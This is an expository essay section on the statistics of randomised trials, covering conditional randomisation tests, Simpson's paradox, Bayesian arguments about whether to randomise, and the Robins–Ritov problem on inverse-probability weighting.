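For a frequentist, the choice of reference set matters even more in the full Boston trial than in the Michigan one. Lin and Wei show that an analyst who ignores the design and holds the group sizes and the number of survivors fixed gets a significance level of about 1 per cent. One who takes the design into account and holds nothing fixed finds an effect barely significant at 5 per cent. If she takes the design into account and also holds those totals fixed, only one result is possible, so her significance level is 100 per cent. Ten infants on standard care and 29 on ECMO could occur only if four deaths on standard care had ended the randomisation, and since five infants died in all, exactly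 one must have died on ECMO.

### Holding part of the draw fixed

Frequentists usually look for a compromise, conditioning on some features of the draw and not on others. In his comment on Basu, Hinkley raised the case of an experimenter who uses randomised blocks and happens to draw a Latin square. Suppose she plants four varieties in each of four blocks, in random order. If the positions along the blocks are treated as columns, 576 of the 331,776 possible layouts are Latin squares.

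Suppose that she draws one of these, and that fertility rises along every block. The plots yield 10, 20, 30 and 40 in order of position, except that each of the four plots with variety A yields 2 more. A's total is 108. Over all the layouts, A could have occupied 256 different sets of plots, and 107 of them would have given a total of 108 or more, nearly always because A would have had more than its share of the more fertile plots. The significance level is therefore 42 per cent. In a Latin square, A can occupy only 24 sets of plots, and only the actual set gives 108, so the level is 1/24, or 4.2 per cent.

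The smaller reference set is the sensible one here. The experimenter knows that the gradient did not favour A, so layouts in which it would have favoured A are a poor guide to the error in hers. But she needs to decide beforehand how she would analyse the other 331,200 layouts too. Otherwise she could use the Latin squares as her reference set only when that helps her case.

*A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments* credits the statistician David Cox with introducing the general method in 1982.

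1. Before seeing the outcomes, divide all the possible allocations into groups that are alike in some stated respect, such as the number of men who receive the treatment. Each allocation must belong to exactly one group.
2. Find the group that contains the actual allocation. This is the reference set.
3. Run the ordinary randomisation test within this set, keeping the relative probabilities of the original draw.

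This controls error because, if the null hypothesis is true, the test wrongly rejects it in at most 5 per cent of the draws within each group, and therefore in at most 5 per cent of all draws.

The paper illustrates the benefit with 50 men and 50 women, half of whom receive a useless treatment. Men tend to have better outcomes. If 35 men and 15 women happen to be treated, the ordinary test finds an effect 21 per cent of the time. In simulations where sex strongly influenced outcomes, the ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis too rarely when 25 men were treated and too often when 30 were. Adjusting the statistic for sex corrected most of this, but the adjusted test still rejected too often when 40 men were treated. The conditional test's rejection rate stayed at 5 per cent in every case, though it lost a little power when the imbalance was large.

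It would also have corrected the false positive in the invented trial of 40 patients if someone had recorded the trait. Every allocation with 14 patients who have the trait in the treated group gives the same difference, so the conditional level is 1.

### Analysing a trial as if the design had been different

A conditional test analyses a trial as if the experimenter had drawn the allocation from a smaller set. Pashley, Basse and Miratrix (2021), in *Conditional As-If Analyses in Randomized Experiments*, ask when this is legitimate. In their simplest case, an experimenter tosses a coin for each of 100 units to decide whether to treat it. If she treats only one, her confidence interval should be wider than if she had treated 50, yet an interval based on all possible tosses would have the same width in both cases. It would be too narrow for the first draw and too wide for the second, though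 right on average. She should therefore analyse the trial as if she had fixed the number of treated units in advance.

They argue that conditioning is meant to make the inference more relevant to the actual allocation, and that it generally does not make the inference more precise. When the estimate is unbiased within every group of allocations, the average variance within the groups equals the overall variance. Conditioning gives some allocations wider intervals and others narrower ones.

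Their main result is that an analysis of this kind is valid if the allocations fall into separate groups, as in the first step above. Some reasonable-sounding rules fail this condition. For example, an experimenter might compare her result only with allocations at least as well balanced as her own, but then her own allocation is always among the worst balanced in its reference set.

Suppose an experimenter treats 5 of 10 units, the treatment does nothing, and each unit's outcome equals a trait she has recorded. The 252 possible allocations form 126 mirror-image pairs, and in general no two pairs are equally unbalanced. If she compares the actual allocation only with those at least as well balanced, it and its mirror image give the largest differences in outcome, so the two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of allocations in the comparison. The p-value is 5 per cent or less for 107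 of the 126 pairs, which means that a rule meant to make the test fairer would produce a false positive 85 per cent of the time. Pashley and colleagues show that if the rule admits only strictly better-balanced allocations, the confidence interval never contains the true effect in this situation.

A less extreme rule would use all allocations whose imbalance is close to the observed one. These sets overlap as well, so the rule has no guarantee either. Pashley and colleagues fix this by having the analyst pick a random number near the observed imbalance and use the allocations close to that number. This restores the error rate, but the interval now depends on a second draw that has nothing to do with the units. This seems a clear example of the kind of randomising that Fisher said had no useful part in forming opinions. The analyst can make the result less arbitrary by repeating the step many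 times and reporting how often each possible effect falls inside the interval.

### Where conditioning should stop

None of these results settles which features the analyst should hold fixed. The error guarantee holds for any grouping she chooses in advance, including a single group of all allocations, so it gives no reason to prefer one grouping over another. Cox advised comparing the data with possible results that match them in every respect, except those that help to discriminate between values of the unknown parameter. The group sizes in the Michigan trial do help, which is why one might let them vary. In an ordinary trial, however, no feature of the allocation helps, and holding all of it fixed leaves no other allocations to compare, so no test is possible.

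Pashley and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, an inference becomes more relevant as the analyst holds more features fixed, until no randomness is left. They recommend conditioning on the few quantities that matter most, and call this answer "simple but vague". Conditioning on even one quantity can leave too few allocations to compare. If an experimenter records weights exactly, two allocations will hardly ever give the same difference in average weight, so she has to round the weights or sort them into bands. Wider bands leave more allocations in the reference set but make them less alike.

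An application in *A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments* shows how much discretion this leaves. A company sent 11 versions of a product to 2,256 people and asked for ratings. It also recorded eight characteristics of each person, such as age and income. These have 79,200 possible combinations, far too many to hold fixed, so the analysts sorted the people into seven clusters, a number they judged reasonable from a graph. The level for the difference between the two best versions was 0.06 without conditioning and 0.04 with it, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated allocations, so part of the gap may be noise. Using six or eight clusters might also have changed the second figure.

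A frequentist can answer that any method of analysis requires choices, and that hers keeps its error rate even if she chooses badly. A poor choice of clusters makes her test less relevant or less powerful, while a Bayesian with a poor prior has no such guarantee on his error rate. The guarantee is an advantage for anyone who has to rely on a stranger's analysis, but the frequentist still has to judge which characteristics affect the outcome.

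In the Michigan trial, the result depends on this judgement. Ware reports that the infant on standard care was the most severely ill in the study. If an analyst holds the group sizes fixed and also requires that the sickest infant receive standard care, the actual allocation is the only one possible, and the level is 1. Royall's 90 per cent is also in doubt, because his calculation treats that infant's death as typical of standard care. An analyst who thought of severity only after the death would lose her error guarantee by conditioning on it, but that would hardly justify a doctor in ignoring severity when deciding how to treat the next baby.

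## Lindley and Novick's death rates: why a Bayesian might still randomise

The Michigan result was in doubt because one infant's severe illness might have explained its death. Lindley describes an invented trial in which an unrecognised trait reverses the result. Forty patients received a treatment and 40 a placebo. Half of the treated patients died, against 60 per cent of the placebo group, so the treatment seemed to cut the death rate by ten percentage points. Later, someone noticed that half of the 80 patients shared a trait and split the results by it.

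| Patients | Treated? | Died | Survived | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | Yes | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| With the trait | No | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Without the trait | Yes | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Without the trait | No | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| All | Yes | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All | No | 24 | 16 | 60% |

The treatment raised the death rate by ten points both among patients with the trait and among those without it. Patients with the trait died much less often whether or not they were treated, and 30 of these 40 patients received the treatment, which made the treated group look better overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

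The figures come from Lindley and Novick's *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979), where the trait is being male and the outcome is recovery. They suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the treatment and been reluctant to give it to women, who recovered less often. They also show that the same numbers can support the opposite choice. Suppose the treatments are instead white and black varieties of a plant, the trait is growing tall, and the outcome is a high yield. The white variety does better overall but worse among tall plants and among short ones. A farmer should still sow the white variety, because its plants more often grow tall. In the medical version, the patients had the trait before treatment, so the doctor should go by the rates within each class.

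Picking the 40 treated patients at random would probably have avoided the reversal. The next table keeps the death rates within each class the same and varies only how many patients with the trait receive the treatment.

| Patients with the trait who are treated | Death rate, treated | Death rate, untreated | Apparent effect | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 50% | +10 points | 59% |
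| 23 | 57% | 53% | +4 points | 13% |
| 25 | 55% | 55% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 26 | 54% | 56% | −2 points | 0.7% |
| 30 | 50% | 60% | −10 points | 0.0007% |

A random draw would put 30 or more of them in the treated group about 7 times in a million. Ignoring chance variation in the death rates, the harmful treatment looks helpful if the treated group includes 26 or more of them, which happens in about one draw in 150.

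### The expected-utility argument

These probabilities describe a draw that nobody has made yet, and a Bayesian planning her own trial has no obvious use for them. She is supposed to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible results, weighted by her own probabilities. Suppose she rates one allocation at u1 and another at u2, and considers letting a chance device pick the first with probability p. The random choice has an expected utility of

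p × u1 + (1 − p) × u2

This can never be higher than the better of u1 and u2. If they are 10 and 8, a fair coin gives 9, so she should choose the first allocation. If both are 10, the coin also gives 10, so she gains nothing by tossing it. The same holds for any number of allocations. Lindley concludes that randomising cannot help and may do harm.

Savage, who had asked Fisher about drawing a Knut Vik square, did not believe this, although he was a leading Bayesian. *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (Kadane and Seidenfeld, 1999) begins with his remark that a naive use of the theory soon makes randomising look worthless, a conclusion he called "untenable". In *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice* (1962), he granted that an ideal Bayesian would just choose the layout he expected to be most informative. He also thought it usually unwise to use a diagonal Latin square just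 because chance had produced it. But he thought randomising was presumably needed because real people have vague opinions and are tempted to deceive themselves, and because an investigation usually concerns more than one person, though he admitted that the matter baffled him.

### Lindley's haphazard allocation

Lindley accepts the expected-utility argument and tries to explain why randomising works well anyway. He calls an allocation haphazard if the experimenter judges it unlikely to be linked to anything that affects the outcome, and he thinks this judgement is what matters. Random numbers are a convenient way to get a haphazard allocation, but she should still inspect the result. If all the treated men turn out to have one blood type and all the untreated men another, and she thinks blood type might matter, she should draw again, even if she had not thought of blood types before. Lindley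 asks why she shouldn't just write down an allocation and inspect that, since she is going to inspect the allocation anyway.

In principle, a Bayesian could calculate the expected utility of every allocation, allowing for each trait it might be linked to. This would be a lot of work, and small changes in her opinions might change the answer. She will probably have thought of the traits with large effects already, so a haphazard allocation should be nearly as good as the best one and much easier to analyse.

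For Lindley, the purpose of a trial is to predict what will happen to the next patient. The analysis is simple if the doctor can regard him as exchangeable with the treated patients, meaning that her probabilities would stay the same if he and one of them swapped places. In the 80-patient trial, the assignment probability was in effect 3/4 for patients with the trait and 1/4 for the others. Half of the patients had the trait, so the death rate among the treated was

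3/4 × 40% + 1/4 × 80% = 50%

Suppose the next patient comes from the same population and his doctor, who doesn't know about the trait, decides without regard to it. His risk with the treatment is

1/2 × 40% + 1/2 × 80% = 60%

Without the treatment it is 50 per cent. He is not exchangeable with the treated patients, and a doctor who assumed that he was would choose wrongly. If every patient had had the same probability of being assigned the treatment, the weights in the trial would also have been about 1/2 each, and the doctor could have applied the trial's death rates to him directly.

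This calculation requires that the way patients were selected for treatment did not depend on the trait. Lindley's definition of "haphazard" requires only that the experimenter sees nothing wrong with the allocation. The doctor who distrusted the treatment might have looked over his own list and found it haphazard, because nobody had recognised the trait. An experimenter who inspects an allocation can find links only to traits she thinks of. A random number table is made without any information about the patients, so using one gives her reason to expect no link to the other traits either. Lindley is right that she needs the absence of a link and not randomness for its own sake, but he makes that absence sound too easy to recognise in an allocation that someone has written down.

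Suppes (1983), in *Arguments for Randomizing*, proposes a rule for the inspection. With 200 pairs of patients, a draw could assign treatment to the first-listed patient in pairs 1 to 50, the second-listed in pairs 51 to 100, and so on. Many experimenters would be unhappy with such a regular allocation. Suppes would measure the complexity of each allocation by the length of the computer program needed to describe it, rule out the simplest ones in advance, and draw from the rest. He accepts that this slightly changes the probabilities of the draw, but doesn't think the change is worth calculating.

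### Rubin's ignorable assignment

Rubin, who had defended the logic of Fisher's test against Basu, gave a Bayesian argument for randomising two years earlier. Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, treats the outcomes that patients would have shown under the other treatment as missing data. The Bayesian wants to know how probable the various possible values of these outcomes are, given everything she has recorded. Let x be the patients' traits, y all their potential outcomes, a the allocation and θ the parameters of her model. The probability of everything together is

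p(x, y, a | θ) = p(x, y | θ) × p(a | x, y, θ)

The first factor on the right describes the patients, and the second describes how they were assigned. Ghosh (2005), in *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis*, shows what this factorisation implies for the missing outcomes.

1. Multiply the two factors by the prior p(θ), and add up the results over every possible value of θ and of the unrecorded traits. This gives a total for each possible set of missing outcomes.
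2. Divide each total by the sum of all the totals. The result is the probability of that set of missing outcomes.
3. If the assignment depended only on recorded quantities, p(a | x, y, θ) is the same number in every term. It therefore cancels in the division, and the Bayesian need not model the assignment.

This is why the Michigan urn's assignment was what Rubin calls ignorable. Assignment in the 80-patient trial would also have been ignorable if the doctor had recorded the trait and deliberately treated patients who had it with probability 3/4 and those who did not with probability 1/4. An analyst would then compare treated and untreated patients within each class and find that the treatment raises the death rate.

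If the doctor was influenced by the trait without recording it, the second factor doesn't cancel, and the analyst has to model how he chose. Suppose she suspects that half of the patients have an unrecorded trait that lowers the death rate by 40 points. If she thinks that 20 of the treated patients have it, death rates of 50 and 60 per cent mean that the treatment lowers the death rate by ten points. If she thinks that 25 have it, the treatment does nothing, and if she thinks that 30 have it, the treatment raises the death rate by ten points. She cannot work out which is right from the death rates alone.

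A random draw removes most of this uncertainty. She would then expect about 20 of the treated patients to have the trait, with a standard deviation of 2.25. Each additional treated patient with the trait changes her estimate of the effect by two points, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 4.5 points from this variation alone. The usual standard error, about 11 points in a trial of this size, already includes this variation.

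Rubin adds that some ignorable assignments still leave the conclusion heavily dependent on the model. Suppose a doctor treats everyone over 60 and nobody younger, and records all the ages. The treated patients are 70 years old on average and half of them die. The untreated patients are 50 on average and 30 per cent of them die. The effect of the treatment then depends on how much each year of age adds to the risk:

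| Added risk per year of age | Effect of the treatment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10 points more deaths |
| 1 point | None |
| 2 points | 20 points fewer deaths |

The trial does little to help choose a row, because no treated patient is the same age as an untreated one. In a randomised trial, the average ages of the two groups might differ by one year instead of 20. Changing the assumption from 0.5 to 2 points per year would then move the estimate by 1.5 points instead of 30.

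This is a strong reason to randomise, though other designs share both advantages. If a doctor recorded an alphabetical list of patients and treated every second one, her assignment would also be ignorable, and both groups would probably include patients of every age. A random draw requires hardly any record, however, and Ghosh quotes Rubin's warning that a more involved way of assigning patients requires a more complex one.

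### Suppes on likelihoods that people can share

Suppes, a philosopher who called himself a semi-Bayesian, considered an urn with 50 balls, either 35 white and 15 black or the other way round. He can draw a ball 12 times, putting it back each time, and must then bet 100 dollars at even odds on one of the two possibilities. He would insist that the urn be thoroughly mixed before every draw.

If the balls are well mixed, the calculation is simple. Drawing a white ball is 7/3 times as probable if most of the balls are white as it is if most are black, and the reverse holds for a black ball. If he draws 8 white and 4 black, that result is (7/3)^4, or about 30, times as probable if most are white, so someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally probable should now be 97 per cent sure that most are white. Without mixing, he would also need opinions about where the balls lay. If someone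 had poured in 15 black balls last and his hand reached only the top layer, he could draw 12 black balls from an urn that was mostly white.

Suppes describes mixing as a way for a Bayesian to replace a very uncertain prior about the positions of the balls with a single distribution that she is confident in. Normally she would narrow a prior by collecting data, but here she does it by changing the urn. Mixing also simplifies her calculations and makes it easier to agree with others. Bayesians can tolerate different priors because enough data will usually bring their conclusions together, but more data may not help if they disagree about the likelihood.

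Lindley and Novick invite readers who worry about small numbers to multiply every figure by 10,000. But if the trait remains unrecorded, two readers can still disagree about the share of treated patients who have it. One who thinks it is half will still conclude that the treatment saves lives, and one who thinks it is three quarters will still conclude that it kills. If the experimenter had drawn the treated patients at random from the 800,000 patients, both readers would have to accept a share very close to half.

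Suppes limits the argument to cases where nothing else supplies the likelihood. Some psychologists test a mathematical theory of perception by giving five or six people 10,000 trials each. The theory gives the probability of each sequence of responses, so the psychologists don't need to choose those people at random. Medicine seldom has theories that give such probabilities.

### Choosing an allocation by hand

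In *A Bayesian Argument in Favor of Randomization* (1982), Swijtink argues that the expected-utility argument fails. He traces the mistake back at least to the statistician Abraham Wald in his dissertation, *Randomization in Experimental Design* (1982). A convincing experiment has many possible allocations that look equally informative "on paper" but may differ in ways that nobody has noted. Randomising prevents these differences from influencing which allocation the experimenter uses. Swijtink argues that randomising can therefore have a higher expected utility than choosing by hand.

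For example, suppose a doctor has two groups of patients with similar records, but one group is healthier. He will treat one group and conclude that the treatment works if that group does better. The treatment has an even chance of working. If it works, the treated group always does better, and if it is useless, the healthier group does better.

| How he decides which group to treat | Chance of treating the healthier group | Chance of a correct conclusion |
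|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 75% |
| His impression of the patients | 80% | 60% |
| The opposite of his impression | 20% | 90% |

Both allocations look equally good to the doctor, so the expected-utility argument implies that he gains nothing by tossing a coin. But if his impressions lead him to the healthier group four times out of five without his noticing, tossing a coin raises his chance of being right from 60 to 75 per cent. The argument covers a choice between a coin and two given allocations, but the doctor has to choose between a coin and his own way of picking an allocation.

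The last row shows that a doctor who knew about his tendency could do better than the coin by reversing his own choice, since the bias would then count against the treatment. He needs the coin only because he doesn't know himself well enough, as Savage had suggested. Treating whichever group came first in the alphabet would work as well as a coin if names had nothing to do with health.

Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern (2009), in *In Defense of Randomization*, give the two roles to different people. A researcher picks one of two patients to examine, and a decision-maker uses the result to choose between two hypotheses. The researcher can see which patients are convenient to examine, for instance because they can come to the clinic. The decision-maker can't see this, but knows that each patient has an even chance of being convenient. Examining a convenient patient indicates the correct hypothesis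 70 per cent of the time, and examining an inconvenient one does so 80 per cent of the time. The decision-maker gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 2 for a wrong one.

If the researcher is free to choose, he picks a convenient patient whenever there is one, which happens three times out of four. The decision-maker is then right 72.5 per cent of the time, and her expected utility is 0.725 − 2 × 0.275 = 0.175. If she insists on a random choice, she is right 75 per cent of the time, and her expected utility is 0.25. The figures are the same if the researcher is a physician who, for ethical reasons, picks the patient more likely to survive.

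Bonassi and his colleagues admit that the decision-maker would also get 0.25 by naming either patient herself, so she needs to take the choice away from the researcher but does not need to randomise. They give two reasons to randomise anyway. First, if the researcher and the decision-maker are the same person, convenience might influence her choice without her realising it. Second, a government agency needs one rule for all researchers, and it is hard to think of another general rule that nobody could exploit. If the rule were "examine the first patient on the list", for example, researchers could arrange the list. The second reason is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on guesses about anyone's unconscious motives.

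### Experiments that have to convince others

Kadane and Seidenfeld distinguish between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. In passages that Ghosh quotes, they say that they would not randomise if only one decision-maker mattered. An experiment to prove must also convince people who don't share the experimenter's opinions or trust her motives. Kadane and Seidenfeld think such people may reasonably want a trial that runs on "automatic pilot" once it has started, so that they needn't judge her intentions. Randomising achieves this, but they deny that it is the only way.

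Suppes shares Lane's concern that readers may suspect an experimenter of favouring the result she hopes for. If she designs the allocation herself, she may favour that result without realising it, but to bias a random design, she would have to break a procedure she had announced. Suppes compares the first fault to a venial sin and the second to a mortal one. He adds that a standard random design takes a sentence to describe, whereas an allocation optimal for one person's prior may need a long and tedious explanation.

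Berry and Kadane (1997), in *Optimal Bayesian Randomization*, give a formal model in which several parties make different decisions and observe different data, and randomising is strictly better than any fixed choice. Bonassi and his colleagues give an example in which randomising helps people reach an agreement. Two funding agencies can afford an experiment only if they share the cost, and they could measure either of two quantities. Each agency thinks one measurement would be informative and the other worthless, but they disagree about which. Each values the informative measurement at 0.36 and pays 0.1, so it would gain 0.26 from its preferred measurement and lose 0.1 on the other. Neither will pay for the other's choice, but if a fair coin decides, each expects to gain 0.08, so both agree. The coin here chooses what to measure, not which patients to treat, but two groups of doctors who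 disagree about an allocation could settle it the same way.

A trial at Johns Hopkins shows how an experiment can convince others without ordinary random allocation. Ghosh describes how a small group of experts agreed on one measure of the outcome and a few diagnostic variables. The organisers recorded each expert's opinion about how patients with given values of these variables would fare on each treatment. For each new patient, they worked out which treatment each expert would prefer and chose at random among those treatments. No patient received a treatment that every expert thought inferior, and the assignment was ignorable because it depended only on recorded variables.

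This is more considerate towards patients than tossing a coin for all of them, although it still uses chance. Its drawback follows from Rubin's argument. If all the experts prefer the same treatment for a certain kind of patient, every such patient receives it, so the trial offers no comparison for them and the analyst has to rely on a model, as with the doctor who treated everyone over 60.

### The best allocation and the least satisfied reader

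If an experimenter trusts her model and has nobody else to convince, she can use the expected-utility argument to find a better design than a random one. Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, recommends choosing the allocation that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated effect. Suppose four patients have severity scores of 1, 3, 4 and 7, two of them will be treated, and she expects the outcome to rise by one point for each point of severity.

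| Groups | Difference in average severity | Squared error from severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7, 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 4, 3 and 7 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 and 3, 4 and 7 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

Severity contributes an average squared error of 6.25 under a random draw and 0.25 under the best split. Other variation between patients adds the same expected amount to each row. Kasy proves that when the recorded traits are continuous, such as exact weight, there is generally a single best allocation, and he advises experimenters to use it. In his slides *Causality and randomization* (2018), he points out that nobody adds random noise to an estimate, and asks why anyone should add it to the assignment. He argues that experimenters need to control who gets the treatment, but don't need to randomise.

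In the example, either half of the best split could receive the treatment with the same expected error, so she can toss a coin to decide which does, as Basu's scientist did after matching his animals. In a larger trial with 80 patients, there are about 10^23 ways to choose 40 for treatment, and a great many are almost as well balanced as the best one. Drawing at random from those raises her expected error very little and gives her some protection against traits that are missing from her model.

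Randomising can also be strictly better under decision theory if the experimenter has to satisfy sceptics. Suppose the doctor with two groups of patients has two readers, one sure that the first group is healthier and the other sure that the second group is. If he treats the first group, the first reader thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the correct conclusion, because a useless treatment would be certain to look effective. The second reader thinks he is certain to be right. If he treats the second group, their estimates are swapped. If he tosses a coin, both think he has a 75 per cent chance. A doctor who wants to satisfy his least satisfied reader as far as possible should therefore toss the coin. The expected-utility argument doesn't apply to him, because he is maximising the lowest of several expected utilities, and tossing a coin can raise the lowest even though it can't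 beat the highest. Some economists explain the popularity of randomised trials in this way.

However, the readers agree only until the coin lands. If it selects the first group, the first reader's figure drops back to 50 per cent. Although he accepted the procedure, he has as much reason to dismiss the result as if the doctor had chosen that group deliberately.

The problem is less serious in larger trials. Suppose ten readers of the 80-patient trial each suspect a different trait, each as common and as powerful as the one in Lindley and Novick's table. The probability that a random draw makes the treatment look helpful because of a given trait is 0.67 per cent, so the probability that this happens with any of the ten is at most 7 per cent. Most draws therefore leave every reader fairly satisfied even after seeing the allocation. An experimenter who chose by hand could reassure readers in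 this way only about the traits she had balanced.

### The draw in a Bayesian analysis

None of these reasons for randomising requires the analyst to compare the result with what other allocations would have produced. Kadane and Seidenfeld reject that kind of analysis outright because it violates the likelihood principle. A Bayesian who randomises to avoid her own bias, or to reassure a regulator, has achieved her aim by the time the trial starts.

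The Bayesian expected about 20 treated patients to have the unrecorded trait, with a standard deviation of 2.25. A frequentist would derive these numbers from the probabilities of the draw, but she derives them from her opinion of the patients, because she knows that 40 of the 80 have the trait and considers each patient equally likely to have it. She would expect the same of the first 40 patients on an alphabetical list if she thought that names were unrelated to the trait. As with Greenland's coin, because the draw was random, she can be sure that she learns nothing about who has the trait from knowing who received the treatment. She could be equally sure if the device had favoured some allocations over others, as long as the patients' characteristics did not influence it.

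*Randomization in Experimental Design* takes a similar view of what belongs in the analysis. Swijtink argues that randomising alone can never validate a statistical analysis, because the analyst must take into account which allocation the experimenter used. But he considers how she obtained that allocation equally relevant. For example, an analyst who knows nothing about any trait should trust the overall death rates more when a random number table picked the patients than when a doctor did.

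Suppes's urn comes closest to giving a Bayesian a reason to use the probabilities of the draw themselves. The 0.7 probability of a white ball is a physical fact about a well-mixed urn, and it goes straight into the likelihood because Suppes doesn't know which ball he has drawn. If the balls were numbered and he wrote the numbers down, the probability of drawing those numbers would cancel, and he would also have to judge that colour is unrelated to number. The analyst of a trial is usually in this second position, because she knows which patients received the treatment. Someone who reads only that 20 of 40 treated patients and 24 of 40 untreated patients died is closer to Suppes's original position. Many different allocations could have produced those totals, so the probability of the totals depends on how probable each allocation was, and a Bayesian can use this without violating the likelihood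 principle.

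## The Robins–Ritov problem: when ignoring the assignment probabilities is costly

A Bayesian who knows how an experimenter randomised can leave the assignment probabilities out of her analysis, because they cancel in Bayes' rule. In 1997, the epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Ya'acov Ritov described a problem in which leaving them out can give her the wrong answer even in a very large trial.

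*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simplified version of the problem. It uses a coin flip to decide whether to measure an expensive quantity, but the mathematics is the same if the flip decides whether to treat a patient. Each patient has a set of recorded traits, X, and there may be 100,000 traits and only 1,000 patients. The experimenter treats each patient with probability π(X). She chooses the function π, which can be arbitrarily complicated but must never fall below some positive number δ.

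Let Y be 1 if a patient would recover with the treatment and 0 if not. Let R be 1 if the patient receives the treatment and 0 if not. The experimenter sees Y only when R is 1. She wants to know ψ, the share of patients who would recover if everyone received the treatment. (To find the treatment's effect, she would estimate the share who would recover without it in the same way, and subtract.)

The unknown is a function θ(x), the chance that a treated patient with traits x recovers. Each patient contributes this factor to the likelihood:

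π(X)^R × (1 − π(X))^(1−R) × θ(X)^(RY) × (1 − θ(X))^(R(1−Y))

The first two terms do not contain θ, so they cancel and the assignment is ignorable. The last two terms equal 1 for an untreated patient, who therefore adds no information about θ. If the Bayesian's prior on θ does not depend on π, neither does her posterior, so she would give the same answer without knowing π.

A frequentist can use π directly by averaging RY/π(X) over all n patients. Each untreated patient then counts as zero, and each treated patient who recovers counts 1/π(X) times. If that patient had a 1/4 chance of treatment, the recovery counts four times, to make up for similar patients who mostly went untreated. This method is inverse-probability weighting, and the average is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

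For each patient, RY/π(X) equals Y/π(X) with probability π(X) and 0 otherwise. Its average over the coin toss is π(X) × Y/π(X) = Y, so the estimator is unbiased however complicated θ is. No patient's term is larger than 1/δ, so the variance of one term is at most 1/δ², and that of the average is at most 1/(nδ²). With 1,600 patients and δ = 1/4, the standard deviation is at most 0.1. Robins and Wasserman also give an interval that contains ψ at least 95 per cent of the time for every possible θ. In this trial it is the estimate plus or minus 0.14, and with a hundred times as many patients the margin would be 0.014.

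### Two hypotheses that look the same without π

*The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that we can restate with 1,600 patients. Each patient has 30 yes-or-no traits. The traits allow more than a billion combinations, so almost certainly no two patients have the same combination. A rule with no visible pattern gives half of the combinations a 3/4 probability of treatment and the other half a 1/4 probability.

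On the constant hypothesis, every treated patient has a 5/8 chance of recovery. On the matching hypothesis, a patient's chance of recovery equals π, perhaps because the experimenter favoured patients she thought would do well. The table gives the expected numbers.

| | Patients | Treated | Recoveries, constant hypothesis | Recoveries, matching hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π = 3/4 | 800 | 600 | 375 | 450 |
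| π = 1/4 | 800 | 200 | 125 | 50 |
| All | 1,600 | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| Recovery rate among the treated | | | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Weighted average | | | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| True value of ψ | | | 5/8 | 1/2 |

Under the matching hypothesis, for example, the weighted average is (450 × 4/3 + 50 × 4)/1,600 = 1/2. Its standard deviation is about 0.02 under this hypothesis and 0.03 under the constant hypothesis, so the average will usually distinguish the two.

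An analyst who doesn't know π cannot sort the patients into the first two rows. Under either hypothesis, she sees patients who each had an even chance of treatment and who recovered 5/8 of the time if treated. Whatever formula she uses, her estimate has the same distribution under both hypotheses, although the correct answers are 1/8 apart. So under at least one of them, her estimate will be wrong by 1/16 or more at least half the time.

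A larger trial doesn't help her as long as the combinations still far outnumber the patients. This is the idea behind Robins and Ritov's theorem that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks towards zero as the trial grows. It is uniformly consistent if, for any accuracy we want, a single sample size is enough to achieve it whatever θ and π are.

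The qualifier "uniformly" is needed because, for one fixed pair of functions on 30 traits, a trial with many billions of patients would include every combination many times, and the analyst could manage without π. Real trials are far smaller. She could instead assume that patients with similar traits have similar chances of recovery. Robins and Wasserman answer that with very many traits, this assumption has to be extremely strong before one patient's result helps much in predicting another's, and that such a strong assumption can bias the estimate badly.

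### What the prior has to contain

The theorem allows a Bayesian to succeed, since she may know π and build it into her prior. Three priors for the 1,600 patients show what difference this makes.

Suppose she thinks each combination's chance of recovery is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. This makes her practically certain about the average, even though it sounds open-minded. Over a billion independent chances, the standard deviation of ψ is about 0.00001, so she will report 1/2 almost regardless of the data, and if the matching hypothesis is true, she will be right by accident.

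She would do better to suppose that the chances vary around an unknown common level, which she then learns from the treated patients. She concludes that ψ is about 5/8, which is correct under the constant hypothesis but wrong under the matching one. Ritov and colleagues find the same weakness in a Bayesian estimator that Li proposed in 2010. That estimator is consistent only if the patients who receive the treatment recover at the same rate as everyone would if treated.

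If her prior allows a separate common level for each value of π, she will estimate the recovery rate at 3/4 in the group where 450 of 600 treated patients recovered, and at 1/4 in the group where 50 of 200 did. She will estimate ψ at 1/2. This is an ordinary Bayesian calculation, and it works under both hypotheses. But she can justify it only if she thinks that patients with the same probability of treatment tend to have similar prospects.

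Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014), in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, argue that a Bayesian often has no reason to think so. They imagine an insurance company that wants to know how many of its members will have a heart attack in the next year. It has data on 5,000 patients from an epidemiologist, who used 300 risk factors to judge who was at high risk and deliberately included more of those people. The company hires the world's leading heart expert to analyse the data. Learning the epidemiologist's inclusion probabilities would not change her opinion about anyone's risk, because they reflect only the views of someone who knows less than she does. Her prior on the risks is therefore independent of π.

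Yet she fully expects π to be higher for people at higher risk, since the epidemiologist has read the same literature. So her prior can be independent of π even when she is nearly sure that π and the risks are correlated. Robins and colleagues extend this to analysts who are not experts, who could question the epidemiologist until he had told them everything he knew about the risks. The inclusion probabilities would then add nothing to their beliefs.

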